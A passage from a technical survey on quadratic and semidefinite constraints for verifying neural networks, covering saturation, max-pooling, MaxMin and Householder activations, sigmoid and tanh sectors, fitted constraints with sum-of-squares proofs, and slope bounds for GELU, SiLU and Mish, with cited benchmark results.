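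The freedom to choose g helps in stability proofs. For example, the system with next state 1.2x − sat(1.2x) diverges if |x| exceeds 5, because the limited input cannot stop the growth. The sector [0, 1] cannot prove convergence for smaller |x|, since it permits w = 0 and hence growth by a factor of 1.2. If we choose g = cx with c slightly above 0.2, then w lies between 1.2x and cx, so the next state has size at most (1.2 − c)|x|, which is less than |x| for nonzero x. The condition |g| ≤ 1 holds for |x| ≤ 1/c, so letting c approach 0.2 proves convergence from every starting point with |x| < 5, the largest possible region. The local sector gives the same result here, because with a single state g is always a multiple of v. With several states, v = Kx for a fixed matrix K, but the optimiser can choose g = Gx with any G that keeps |g| ≤ 1 on the region in question.

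An exact description does not guarantee a tight semidefinite program. The table gives the largest w at v = 0 that the lifted program for one neuron permits when |v| ≤ 5. The true value is 0.

| Constraints on w | Largest w at v = 0 |
|---|---|
| Sector [0, 1] | 2.50 |
| Two ReLUs, constrained separately | 2.05 |
| Sector [0.2, 1] | 2.00 |
| Sector [0, 1] and 1 − w² ≥ 0 | 0.98 |
| The three exact constraints | 0.92 |
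| Sector [0.2, 1] and 1 − w² ≥ 0 | 0.67 |

Adding the products between the two ReLUs lowers 2.05 to 0.92. The last row is the best that any convex relaxation can achieve, because the line from (−5, −1) to (1, 1) passes through (0, 2/3). The proof is a single identity:

w − (v + 2)/3 − (5/12)(w − v/5)(w − v) + (1/3)(1 − w²) = −(3w − v − 2)²/12.

The second term on the left is the local sector multiplied by 5/12, and the third is the range limit multiplied by 1/3. Both terms are non-negative for saturation and the right side is never positive, so w ≤ (v + 2)/3. The local sector follows from the exact description and the limit |v| ≤ 5, but it is worth adding because the program does not derive it automatically.

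Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, fit quadratic constraints to sampled points of a function and prove that each one holds on a whole interval. For saturation on [−5, 5], they use four fitted constraints and the bound 1 − w² ≥ 0 on the output w. They compared these constraints with a locally tightened sector, applied to the dead-zone form, by computing the smallest ellipsoid that the state of a car's active suspension cannot leave. The suspension's control force saturates at 100 newtons.

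The objective, −log det P for the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1, was 30.95 with the fitted constraints and 41.73 with the sector. The volume is proportional to det(P)^(−1/2), so the difference of 10.78 means that the fitted constraints shrink the volume by a factor of e^5.39, or about 219. This ellipsoid is in an augmented state space, where moderate reductions along many axes multiply. In eight dimensions, for example, a factor of 219 corresponds to roughly halving the average axis. For the projected ellipsoids, the objectives were 9.71 and 14.60, which gives a volume ratio of about 11.5.

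Because the two forms are equivalent, the gain must come from the constraints, not from abandoning the dead-zone form. But the comparison changes all five constraints at once, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from 1 − w² ≥ 0, which needs no fitting.

### Max-pooling

Max-pooling replaces each window of values, often a small square of an image, by the largest value in it. For two inputs, the exact description is

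w ≥ v₁, w ≥ v₂, (w − v₁)(w − v₂) = 0.

The constraints w ≥ v₁, w ≥ v₂ and (w − v₁)(w − v₂) = 0 describe two-input max-pooling, w = max(v₁, v₂). They are the ReLU constraints for output r = w − v₁ and pre-activation v₂ − v₁, because max(v₁, v₂) = v₁ + ReLU(v₂ − v₁). Without the two linear inequalities, the equality also permits w = min(v₁, v₂).

For n inputs, the corresponding product has n factors and is not quadratic. There are three ways round this:

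| Description of the maximum of n inputs | Extra unknowns | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| A tree of two-input maxima | n − 2 | Yes |
| w ≥ vᵢ, with weights sᵢ ≥ 0 that sum to 1 and satisfy sᵢ(w − vᵢ) = 0 | n | Yes |
| w ≥ vᵢ and w² ≤ v₁² + … + vₙ² | 0 | No |

In the second row, at least one weight is positive, which forces w to equal the input with that weight. The third row uses only the fact that w is one of the inputs. If four inputs all equal 1, the third row permits any w from 1 to 2. Interval bounds can shorten all three descriptions, since an input whose upper bound lies below another input's lower bound cannot be the maximum.

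For differences, suppose v₁ is the maximum at the first network input and v₂′ at the second. Then w − w′ = v₁ − v₂′ is at most v₁ − v₁′ and at least v₂ − v₂′, so Δw lies between Δv₁ and Δv₂. With two inputs this holds in every case, which gives the incremental constraint (Δw − Δv₁)(Δw − Δv₂) ≤ 0. With multiplier 2 it proves that the maximum has Lipschitz constant 1, because

Δv₁² + Δv₂² − Δw² + 2(Δw − Δv₁)(Δw − Δv₂) = (Δw − Δv₁ − Δv₂)².

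*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) includes pooling in a layer-by-layer SDP. Each boundary between layers has a matrix that weights the differences there. A layer with input u and output y must satisfy ΔyᵀXΔy ≤ ΔuᵀX₋Δu, where X₋ is the matrix at its input and X is the matrix at its output. Chaining these inequalities bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. For max-pooling, the matrices must be diagonal, with one entry per channel (one of the parallel images that a convolutional layer produces). The condition then requires each entry of X₋ to be at least μ² times the corresponding entry of X, where μ is the Lipschitz constant of the pooling layer.

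An example shows why a full matrix would be unsound. Suppose a window has two positions, and the values go from (0, 0) to (1, 0) in one channel and from (0, 5) to (1, 5) in another. Both channels change by (1, 0), so the difference between them stays the same at each position. But the first channel's maximum rises by 1 while the second's stays at 5, so the difference between the outputs changes. With a matrix X₋ that weights only the difference between channels, the measured change at the input would be zero despite this change at the output.

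The constant μ depends on whether windows overlap. If the window is as wide as the stride, the step from one window to the next, each value belongs to one window and μ = 1. With overlap, one value can be the maximum of several windows. If at most m windows share a value, summing over the windows gives ‖Δw‖² ≤ m‖Δv‖². Changing only a value that is the maximum of m windows attains this bound, so μ = √m. Pauli and colleagues give the example of AlexNet, an image classifier whose windows are 3 × 3 with stride 2. A value can belong to four of these windows, so μ = 2. AlexNet has three such layers, which together multiply a norm-product bound by 2³ = 8.

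*LipKernel*, by Pauli and colleagues, also allows overlap and builds the same condition into training. For a convolution followed by an activation and a pooling layer, μ²X replaces X in the LMI.

The constant μ captures less than the two-input constraint. If both inputs of a window rise by 1, the two-input constraint forces Δw = 1, while the Lipschitz condition permits values up to √2. However, the Lipschitz condition adds no unknowns, and it lets the SDP cover pooling layers, which the original LipSDP cannot handle. On LeNet-5, an early classifier of handwritten digits, the resulting bound was smaller than the one obtained by applying LipSDP to pieces of the network and multiplying the results.

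### Why one rewriting of MaxMin fails

MaxMin takes two values and outputs the larger, then the smaller. GroupSort sorts larger groups of values in the same way. Designers of networks with small Lipschitz constants like these functions because they rearrange values without shrinking them.

Sorting has Lipschitz constant 1. It preserves the Euclidean norm of a vector, and the dot product of two vectors is largest when their entries are in the same order, so sorting never increases the distance between two vectors.

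In *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, Pauli and colleagues first try to recover this constant by writing MaxMin with two ReLUs:

w₁ = v₂ + ReLU(v₁ − v₂), w₂ = v₂ − ReLU(v₂ − v₁).

With one slope constraint per ReLU, the best result is ρ = 2, a Lipschitz bound of √2. This is because, when v₁ rises by 1 and v₂ stays fixed, the constraints permit the first ReLU to rise by 1 and the second to fall by 1, which raises both MaxMin outputs by 1. This cannot happen with actual inputs, because the outputs of MaxMin always have the same sum as its inputs. The two ReLUs receive opposite inputs, so their outputs always differ by v₁ − v₂, but the separate constraints do not include this relation.

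The fault lies in using two ReLUs, not in rewriting as such. A single r = ReLU(v₁ − v₂) is enough, with w₁ = v₂ + r and w₂ = v₁ − r. The sum is then correct automatically, and

‖Δw‖² = ‖Δv‖² − 2Δr(Δv₁ − Δv₂ − Δr).

The subtracted term is twice the slope constraint, so it is never negative, and the SDP recovers the Lipschitz constant 1.

### Constraints from preservation of the sum

For groups of any size, Pauli and colleagues use the two properties of sorting directly. Write s_v and s_w for the sums of Δv and Δw over one group. Then

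λ(‖Δv‖² − ‖Δw‖²) + γ(s_v² − s_w²) ≥ 0

for every λ ≥ 0 and every real γ. The first term is non-negative because sorting has Lipschitz constant 1, and the second is zero because sorting preserves the sum. In matrix form, the constraint is ΔvᵀTΔv − ΔwᵀTΔw ≥ 0 with T = λI + γ11ᵀ, where 1 is the vector of ones.

The paper's lemma also includes multiples of s_w(s_v − s_w) and s_v(s_v − s_w), which are zero for the same reason. Since s_v² − s_w² is the sum of these two products, one of the three terms is redundant. In the feedforward networks that Pauli and colleagues tested, the γ term alone gave the same bounds as all three.

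For one hidden layer with input weights W₀ and output weights W₁, the LMI splits into two conditions:

W₁ᵀW₁ ⪯ T and W₀ᵀTW₀ ⪯ ρI.

Suppose one input x feeds a MaxMin pair with the values x and −x, and the network adds the two outputs. The result is always 0. The Lipschitz property alone gives T = 2I and a bound of 2, the same as the norm product. If the program also uses the fact that MaxMin preserves the sum of its inputs, then T = 11ᵀ satisfies the first condition and W₀ᵀTW₀ is 0. The resulting Lipschitz bound is 0, which proves that the network is constant.

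For a single pair, these constraints describe the possible differences exactly. The only nonlinear relation is w₁ − w₂ = |v₁ − v₂|, and an absolute value can change by any amount up to the size of the change in its argument. For larger groups, the constraints also permit changes that sorting cannot produce. For example, if three inputs change by 1, 1 and 0, no sorted output can change by more than 1, but the constraints permit output changes of (4/3, 1/3, 1/3) because this vector has the same sum and Euclidean length as (1, 1, 0).

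Pauli and colleagues trained MaxMin networks on handwritten digits and compared upper bounds on their Lipschitz constants. They computed lower bounds from the largest gradient across 200,000 random inputs.

| Layers and units per layer | Lower bound | Sum-preserving constraints | Two-ReLU form | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 units | 20.98 | 22.59 | 23.92 | 23.46 |
| 5 layers, 64 units | 232.21 | 386.81 | 623.4 | 520.73 |
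| 8 layers, 64 units | 257.63 | 722.34 | 1,683.7 | 1,241 |
| 18 layers, 64 units | 523.85 | 22,842 | not given | 84,384 |

For the smallest network, a search through all sorting patterns gave an upper bound of 22.02, so the new bound is at most 3% above that. The two-ReLU form does worse than the norm product in all four-way comparisons shown here, even though it requires an SDP. It also took 1,426 seconds on the eight-layer network, compared with 116 for the new constraints. At 18 layers, the new bound is 44 times the lower bound. Part of that gap may come from the sampling, which can miss the steepest points.

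When the attacker's limit applied to each pixel separately, the new constraints gave slightly looser bounds than the two-ReLU form for two of the shallow networks, for example 885.89 instead of 870.8 with 64 units.

### Householder activations

A Householder activation leaves v unchanged if hᵀv ≥ 0 and otherwise reflects it to (I − 2hhᵀ)v, where h is a fixed vector of length 1. MaxMin is the case h = (1, −1)/√2. Along h the function takes an absolute value, hᵀw = |hᵀv|, and perpendicular to h it changes nothing. The constraints for GroupSort therefore carry over with I − hhᵀ in place of 11ᵀ. (The last step of the proof by Pauli and colleagues still prints 11ᵀ, but the lemma itself is correct.)

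For pointwise constraints on a single group, *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* gives the complete set. A matrix M defines a valid constraint on (v, w) if and only if

[I; I]ᵀM[I; I] ⪰ 0 and [I; I − 2hhᵀ]ᵀM[I; I − 2hhᵀ] ⪰ 0,

where ⪰ 0 means positive semidefinite. The two conditions cover the unchanged and the reflected case. Each case applies only on one side of the plane hᵀv = 0, but a quadratic form takes the same value at v and −v, and one of these is always on the correct side. The form must therefore be non-negative for all v. No copositive matrices appear, so a solver can impose the complete set exactly.

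For MaxMin, the equality (w₁ − w₂)² = (v₁ − v₂)² passes the test with either sign. For differences, only the inequality (Δw₁ − Δw₂)² ≤ (Δv₁ − Δv₂)² is guaranteed, because the two network inputs may fall on opposite sides of the plane v₁ = v₂.

This result does not follow by substitution from the complete set for ReLU. The paper writes the Householder function as v + A₁ReLU(A₂v), where every entry of A₂v is −hᵀv. A₁ can be chosen to be invertible, but A₂ is singular for groups of two or more. Every ReLU constraint therefore gives a valid Householder constraint, but some Householder constraints may not come from any ReLU constraint.

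Layers usually contain many groups, and the paper conjectures that a similar construction works for them. That construction would again need copositivity conditions. For example, with two MaxMin pairs, w₁ − w₂ and w₃ − w₄ are both non-negative, so (w₁ − w₂)(w₃ − w₄) ≥ 0 is a valid constraint. When neither pair changes order, the product equals (v₁ − v₂)(v₃ − v₄), which is not a positive semidefinite form. Semidefinite conditions for each combination of cases would still be sound, but they would exclude this constraint.

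## Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh, since 1/(1 + e^(−v)) = ½ + ½tanh(v/2). Three conditions describe ReLU exactly, but no finite list of quadratic inequalities can do the same for sigmoid or tanh, because neither function satisfies a polynomial equation in v and w, even on a short interval. Each added inequality tightens the description but requires one more multiplier per neuron.

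### The correct slopes

The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh²(v), which equals 1 at v = 0 and tends to 0 as v → ±∞, so its slope interval is [0, 1]. By the chain rule, the sigmoid's derivative is a quarter of 1 − tanh²(v/2), so its slope interval is [0, 1/4]. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022) use this interval in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, but much of the literature, including Fazlyab and colleagues, uses [0, 1] for the sigmoid. The wider interval is sound because it contains the correct one, but it loosens a Lipschitz bound by a factor of four in every layer.

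For one hidden layer, the correct slope constraint is Δw(Δv/4 − Δw) ≥ 0. Substituting Δw = Δu/4 gives Δu(Δv − Δu) ≥ 0, up to a positive factor, which is the constraint for the interval [0, 1]. The output change W₁Δw is ¼W₁Δu, so the best Lipschitz bound is exactly a quarter of the one for [0, 1]. Each further hidden layer adds another factor of four. With five hidden layers, using [0, 1] instead of [0, 1/4] makes the bound 4⁵ = 1,024 times too large and the input change certified as harmless 1,024 times smaller. The product of norms changes by the same factor, so comparing it with the SDP bound does not reveal the mistake if both use the wrong slope.

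Any constraint on tanh becomes a constraint on the sigmoid if one replaces v by v/2 and w by 2w − 1. For example, the sector w(v − w) ≥ 0 becomes, after division by 4,

(w − ½)(½ + v/4 − w) ≥ 0.

This is a sector [0, 1/4] with its corner at (0, ½), where the sigmoid crosses the vertical axis. The offset brings in the constant 1, so the matrix now acts on (v, w, 1):

[0, 1/8, −1/16; 1/8, −1, 1/2; −1/16, 1/2, −1/4].

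The same substitution turns the range limit 1 − w² ≥ 0 into w(1 − w) ≥ 0. The rest of this section is therefore mostly about tanh.

### What the range limit repairs

The sector [0, 1] ignores saturation: at v = 5 it permits every w from 0 to 5, while tanh(5) is about 0.9999. The range limit 1 − w² ≥ 0 repairs this. With multiplier ½ it proves that the output never exceeds 1, because

1 − w = ½(1 − w²) + ½(1 − w)².

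For positive v, the remaining set lies between w = 0 and the smaller of v and 1. For negative v, it is the mirror image. The saturation function runs along the outer edge of this set, and tanh lies just inside it. The range limit does not move the edge at w = 0, so the constraints still permit w = 0 at v = 5. The zero function satisfies both constraints, so they are not enough to prove that a neuron responds to its input.

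### Sectors centred at several points

A sector with its corner elsewhere on the curve can exclude these low values. Fazlyab and colleagues enclose tanh in the intersection of three sectors. Corners at v = 0, 1 and −1 are one workable choice.

To derive the sector at v = 1, find the smallest and largest slopes of chords from the point (1, tanh 1), where tanh 1 ≈ 0.7616. The slope tends to 0 as the other end moves away to the right or left. It is largest when the chord is tangent to the curve at its other end, near v = −0.46, where it is about 0.8162. Rounding up gives

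(w − tanh 1)(w − tanh 1 − 0.817(v − 1)) ≤ 0,

which holds for every real v. Replacing (v, w) by (−v, −w) gives the sector at v = −1. The table shows the values of w that each set of constraints permits.

| v | tanh(v) | Sector [0, 1] | Sector and range limit | With sectors at ±1 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.353 to 0.464 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.762 only |
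| 2 | 0.964 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.762 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 1 | 0.762 to 1 |

The corner must lie exactly on the graph because the two lines meet at v = 1, where the constraint reduces to (w − tanh 1)² ≤ 0. Rounding tanh 1 to 0.76 in the constraint makes the true function violate it at that point. Adding a small positive constant to the right-hand side restores soundness.

Newton and Papachristodoulou use two sectors for each function, with corners at a chosen point and its mirror image. In the right-hand sector, the upper line is tangent to the curve, as above, and the lower line passes through the point where the curve reaches the neuron's upper bound from interval arithmetic. Unlike a single sector, two sectors can follow the change from convex to concave at the centre of the curve, but they double the number of inequalities.

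The extra sectors help less in an SDP than the table suggests, because an SDP can in effect average over several points of the permitted set. In the lifted program for one neuron with |v| ≤ 5, the sector and the range limit permit w up to 0.98 at v = 0, as for saturation, which has the same constraints. Adding the sectors at ±1 lowers this only to 0.92, even though any single point in the sector [0, 1] with v = 0 must have w = 0. No convex relaxation can go below about 0.48, the height at which the tangent from the curve's left endpoint crosses v = 0. Better quadratic constraints could therefore lower the bound further, and a sector fitted to the interval is one of them.

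### Constraints from odd symmetry

Tanh is an odd function: if (v, w) lies on its graph, so does (−v, −w). The chord constraint between two neurons therefore has a second version, for the chord from (−v₂, −w₂) to (v₁, w₁):

(w₁ + w₂)((v₁ + v₂) − (w₁ + w₂)) ≥ 0.

For the network f(x) = tanh(x + 0.1) + tanh(0.1 − x), the two pre-activations always sum to 0.2. The odd constraint therefore becomes f(0.2 − f) ≥ 0, which keeps the output between 0 and 0.2 for every x. The true maximum is 2tanh(0.1), about 0.199. Without the odd constraint, the sector, the range limit and the ordinary chord constraint together permit w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 at x = 5, which gives an output of 1.

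The sigmoid is symmetric about the point (0, ½), so its version includes the constant 1:

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)((v₁ + v₂)/4 − (w₁ + w₂ − 1)) ≥ 0.

Like the ordinary chord constraint between neurons, both versions can be false for differences between two inputs.

For a whole layer, the earlier form wᵀQ(v − w) ≥ 0 required the off-diagonal entries of Q to be at most 0. For an odd function, they may have either sign, as long as their absolute values in each row and column sum to no more than the diagonal entry. The same freedom applies to Zames–Falb multipliers, which relate a neuron's values at different times. *Multipliers for nonlinearities with monotone bounds* (2020) notes that oddness allows a much wider class of these multipliers, and proves an intermediate result for functions that are only approximately odd. The approximately odd case matters because tanh is no longer odd when its values are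 measured from a point other than the origin.

### Fitting a constraint and proving it

A useful quadratic need not be a sector. For example, every point of the tanh graph satisfies

w(1 + v) ≥ v.

For v ≥ 0 this follows from e^(2v) ≥ 1 + 2v, which gives 1 − tanh(v) = 2/(e^(2v) + 1) ≤ 1/(1 + v). For v between −1 and 0, tanh(v) ≥ v gives w(1 + v) ≥ v + v² ≥ v, and for v below −1, w(1 + v) is positive while v is negative. The boundary is a hyperbola instead of a pair of lines, and it needs no rounded corner. It raises the lower limit on w at v = 5 from 0 to 5/6, which is higher than the limit from the sector at v = 1.

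Khalife and colleagues automate the search for such curves. Their method has four steps.

1. **Sample.** Choose a piece of the graph and take sample points on it. Take further samples along the whole graph, and some points off the graph that the constraint should exclude.
2. **Fit.** Look for a quadratic q(v, w) with six coefficients, for v², w², vw, v, w and 1. It should be at least a small margin above 0 at the points on the graph and at least the same margin below 0 at the excluded points. Misses are allowed at a price, and the program minimises their weighted sum plus a small penalty on large coefficients. This is a convex quadratic program of the same form as a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two sets of points.
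3. **Enclose.** Divide the range of v into intervals and approximate tanh on each by a polynomial p, with a proven bound ε on the error. The graph then lies in the band −ε ≤ w − p(v) ≤ ε.
4. **Prove.** Show that q is non-negative on every band. To do so, write the band and the interval as polynomial inequalities gⱼ ≥ 0, and search for polynomials σⱼ, each a sum of squares, such that q − σ₁g₁ − σ₂g₂ − … is also a sum of squares. Wherever all the gⱼ are non-negative, so is q.

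The fit alone is not a proof, because it allows errors even at the sample points. The proof in step 4 resembles the S-procedure, except that the multipliers are polynomials instead of numbers. A computer can find these multipliers by solving an SDP, because a polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals zᵀGz for a positive semidefinite matrix G, where z is a vector of monomials in the variables.

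For tanh on [−20, 20], the fit uses a margin of 0.01 and 5,000 samples along the whole graph. It produces one constraint from each of four overlapping pieces of the left half. The pieces on [−4, −1.5] and [−2, 0] give upper limits on w, and those on [−2, −0.7] and [−1.2, −0.5] give lower limits. Odd symmetry gives four more constraints, and the range limit 1 − w² ≥ 0 is the ninth.

The proof replaces tanh with a constant on each of [−20, −6] and [6, 20], which is accurate because tanh(6) is within 0.000013 of 1. Between −6 and 6, it uses a polynomial of degree seven on each of eight intervals. Each polynomial interpolates tanh at Chebyshev nodes, which are points chosen to keep the error small. The error bounds also cover the rounding of the coefficients.

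The fit needs a margin because the test uses bands around the curve. A quadratic whose boundary crosses a band is negative somewhere in that band, so the test would reject even a valid sector whose corner lies on the curve. For large v, the range limit is also too close to the graph to pass, but it follows directly from the definition of tanh and doesn't need to be proved this way.

Solvers find sums of squares numerically, so the resulting certificates can contain rounding errors. Khalife and colleagues therefore also verify the constraints in Frama-C, a program-analysis platform, using two solvers for logical formulas. They leave a full treatment of floating-point errors in their own procedure to future work.

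### The tanh benchmark

Khalife and colleagues tested the nine constraints by using them to compute upper and lower bounds on each output of tanh networks with random weights and two outputs. Every input lay between −1 and 1. They varied the number of inputs (10, 20 or 40), hidden layers (2, 4 or 6) and neurons per layer (16, 32 or 64), and averaged over 100 networks for each of the 27 architectures. They used interval arithmetic to confirm that all pre-activations stayed within [−20, 20], where the constraints hold.

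The same SDP gave output intervals 38.7% to 94.8% wider with only the sector [0, 1] and the range limit than with the fitted family. The comparison with α-CROWN, which encloses each activation between two lines and optimises their slopes, was less one-sided. The table gives the extra width relative to the fitted family (negative for narrower intervals) and the average time per network.

| Inputs | Layers × width | Extra width, sector and range | Extra width, α-CROWN | Time, fitted family | Time, sector and range | Time, α-CROWN |
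|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 16 | 72.4% | −1.5% | 0.59 s | 0.36 s | 3.35 s |
| 10 | 6 × 16 | 94.7% | −24.5% | 3.66 s | 0.65 s | 23.16 s |
| 10 | 2 × 64 | 87.7% | 2.0% | 10.82 s | 1.28 s | 4.03 s |
| 10 | 6 × 64 | 87.7% | 10.1% | 300.8 s | 14.6 s | 22.6 s |
| 40 | 2 × 16 | 38.7% | 2.6% | 1.65 s | 0.43 s | 3.80 s |
| 40 | 6 × 16 | 93.3% | −13.8% | 6.29 s | 0.84 s | 22.44 s |
| 40 | 2 × 64 | 73.0% | 18.7% | 17.67 s | 2.55 s | 3.29 s |
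| 40 | 6 × 64 | 84.4% | 24.8% | 378.0 s | 17.6 s | 21.7 s |

In the narrow networks, more layers favoured α-CROWN. At width 16 its intervals were 7.9% narrower on average, and at worst the fitted family's intervals were about a third wider than α-CROWN's. In the table's wide networks, more layers had the opposite effect. From width 32 upwards the fitted family was tighter in nearly all cases, and at width 64 in every case, with α-CROWN's intervals up to 26.6% wider. More inputs also tended to favour the fitted family. The paper connects this with the known loss of precision of linear bounds in wide networks, but does not explain α-CROWN's advantage in narrow, deep ones. α-CROWN may do better there because it adapts its lines to each neuron's interval, while the fitted constraints are the same for every neuron.

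Two other tools gave wider intervals on average. NNV, which propagates star sets, gave intervals 35.5% to 103.8% wider. CORA, which propagates zonotopes (images of boxes under linear maps), gave intervals 10.0% to 36.4% wider but never took more than 0.13 seconds.

The gain over the sector constraint takes much more computing time in large networks. The largest case took 21 times as long with nine multipliers per neuron as with two. The times for α-CROWN are not directly comparable, because it ran on a graphics processor and the others did not.

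The benchmark also compares the fitted family with the weakest reasonable alternative. It omits the sectors at several centres, the constraints between neurons, and sectors fitted to each neuron's interval, so it does not show how much of the improvement requires fitting. The advantage over the other tools was smaller on a trained network, an aircraft controller with 27 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 tanh neurons. The fitted family's bounds were on average 6.4% tighter than NNV's and 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's. Computing them took 28.5 seconds, compared with 18.6 for NNV and 3.6 for α-CROWN.

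### Polynomial multipliers

The fit-and-prove method uses polynomial multipliers to check the constraints and ordinary multipliers for the network, whereas Newton and Papachristodoulou use polynomial multipliers for the network itself. They rely on the Positivstellensatz, a theorem of algebra. By this theorem, if polynomial constraints have no common solution, then some algebraic identity proves it. The identity may multiply constraints by sums of squares and by each other. The S-procedure is the special case in which every multiplier is a number and no constraint multiplies another.

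For a single neuron with v between 1 and 5, the sector constraint w(v − w) ≥ 0 gives vw ≥ w² ≥ 0, and dividing by v gives w ≥ 0. Constant multipliers cannot reproduce this division, and the best lower bound they give on w at v = 3 is (3 − √13)/2, about −0.30. Multipliers that are polynomials in v and w can reproduce it approximately, proving w ≥ −ε for any ε > 0 if their degree is high enough.

Higher degrees make the matrices much larger, so the method depends on splitting them by neighbouring layers, as Batten and colleagues do for ReLU. Newton and Papachristodoulou leave out the n(n − 1)/2 chord constraints between pairs of the n neurons, because those linking distant layers would prevent this splitting. Constraints from odd symmetry have the same drawback.

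In tests on random networks, splitting made the sigmoid and tanh problems much faster to solve when the multipliers had the lowest possible degree. With degree-two multipliers and eight neurons per layer, splitting scaled worse than not splitting. The clearest accuracy result is for ReLU. In a network with eight layers of eight neurons, degree-two multipliers gave nearly exact bounds, while those of the lowest degree were only as accurate as the SDP of Fazlyab and colleagues.

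The evidence for the smooth functions is weaker. The paper reports tight bounds for a sigmoid network with ten layers of 50 neurons and a tanh network with twelve layers of five, but compares them only with bounds from interval arithmetic. The sigmoid network's true outputs were also nearly identical, so that test provides little evidence about networks whose outputs vary.

### Replacing tanh by an algebraic function

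Another way to avoid the slack is to change the activation function. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Rational Neural Network Controllers*, propose

w = 4v/(v² + 4),

which a single equation describes exactly: w(v² + 4) − 4v = 0. This equation has degree three, but with an extra unknown z = v² it becomes the quadratic wz + 4w − 4v = 0. A designer who trains a controller with this function loses nothing in describing it.

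The rational function is a poor substitute for tanh in a controller that already uses tanh. It reaches 1 at v = 2 and then falls towards 0. At v = 5 it is 0.69, so a large error signal would produce a weaker response than a moderate one. A stability proof for the substituted controller does not extend to the original unless it also accounts for the difference between the two functions.

Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, choose a function that keeps the shape of tanh:

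w = cv/√(1 + c²v²).

The function w = cv/√(1 + c²v²) is odd, increases everywhere and tends to ±1. The conditions vw ≥ 0 and w²(1 + c²v²) = c²v² describe it exactly, and an extra unknown for the product vw makes them quadratic. With c = 1.171, the value plotted in the paper, the function differs from tanh by at most about 0.044, near v = 0.43 and, with the opposite sign, near v = 2.

Adding an error term δ to the output, with δ² ≤ Δ, extends the analysis to an existing tanh network. For c = 1.171, Δ = 0.002 is large enough. The resulting constraints hold for every real v, so the analysis needs no interval bounds from layer to layer.

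However, the error band is as wide at the origin as elsewhere. At v = 0 it allows any w with |w| ≤ 0.045, while tanh(0) = 0. A proof that uses only the band can therefore generally show only that a system settles near an equilibrium at 0, not that it converges to it. Adding the sector [0, 1] removes this obstacle, because the sector forces w = 0 at v = 0.

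## GELU, SiLU and other non-monotone activations

GELU, SiLU (also called Swish) and Mish are smooth functions similar to ReLU, but they decrease on part of the negative axis. The language models GPT and BERT use GELU, and LLaMA uses a variant of SiLU. All three functions have the form φ(v) = vF(v), where F rises smoothly from 0 to 1. F is the standard normal distribution function Φ for GELU, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−v)) for SiLU, and tanh(ln(1 + e^v)) for Mish.

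Most methods for general activation functions assume slopes in [0, 1]. These three functions violate this assumption because their slopes are negative for some v and exceed 1 for others. A function of one variable is the derivative of a convex function exactly when it never decreases, so proofs that assume the activation is such a derivative do not cover these functions either.

### Slope and sector bounds

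The slope of GELU is Φ(v) + vΦ′(v). Since Φ″(v) = −vΦ′(v), the derivative of this slope is (2 − v²)Φ′(v), which is zero only at v = ±√2. The slope tends to 0 as v → −∞ and to 1 as v → ∞, so its extreme values are at v = ±√2. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* gives this derivation and obtains 1.1289 for the largest slope. For SiLU, the same steps lead to v tanh(v/2) = 2, whose solutions are v ≈ ±2.399. The slope at these solutions equals ½ + v/4, so its extreme values are 1.0998 and −0.0998.

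For both GELU and SiLU, the smallest and largest slopes add up to 1 because F(−v) = 1 − F(v), which makes φ(v) equal to v/2 plus an even function. The slope of an even function takes opposite values at v and −v, so the slopes of φ are symmetric about ½. Mish lacks this symmetry, and its extreme slopes have to be found numerically.

| | GELU | SiLU | Mish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest slope | −0.1289 at v = −1.414 | −0.0998 at v = −2.399 | −0.1125 at v = −2.26 |
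| Largest slope | 1.1289 at v = 1.414 | 1.0998 at v = 2.399 | 1.0885 at v = 1.49 |
| Sector | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Minimum value | −0.1700 at v = −0.752 | −0.2785 at v = −1.278 | −0.3088 at v = −1.192 |

Activations of the form w = vF(v), with F(v) between 0 and 1, lie in the sector [0, 1] because w/v = F(v). The related function LiSHT, v·tanh(v), lies in the sector [−1, 1] because tanh(v) is between −1 and 1. Its slopes range from −1.1997 to 1.1997.

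These values need to be rounded outward before they go into a program. Many software libraries also offer a faster version of GELU that replaces Φ with an expression containing tanh. The largest slope of that version is about 1.1290, slightly outside the interval for exact GELU. The interval [−0.13, 1.13] contains the slopes of both versions.

### Constraints on a single input

Because GELU lies in the sector [0, 1], any stability proof for ReLU that uses only this sector also holds for GELU. Proving contraction still requires the slope bounds. For example, all trajectories of the scalar system xₖ₊₁ = 0.95·GELU(xₖ) tend to 0, but the distance between two states at 1.4 and 1.5 grows from 0.1 to 0.107 in one step.

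The minimum value removes most of the slack that the sector leaves at negative v:

w ≥ −0.17.

The symmetry of GELU gives a second constraint. Since φ(v) − v = φ(−v), the difference w − v has the same minimum, and therefore

w ≥ v − 0.17.

GELU, written w = GELU(v), satisfies the two linear ReLU constraints, w ≥ 0 and w ≥ v, once each is relaxed by 0.17 to w ≥ −0.17 and w ≥ v − 0.17. Together with the sector [0, 1], these place GELU between ReLU(v) − 0.17 and ReLU(v). The same bounds hold for SiLU with 0.2785 in place of 0.17.

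Complementarity also survives in a relaxed form. For ReLU, w(v − w) is zero. For GELU it equals v²Φ(v)(1 − Φ(v)), whose largest value is just below 0.148, so

0 ≤ w(v − w) ≤ 0.148.

The equality becomes two inequalities, each with its own non-negative multiplier. At v = 5, the upper limit raises the smallest permitted w from 4.83 to 4.97. For SiLU, the upper limit is 0.44.

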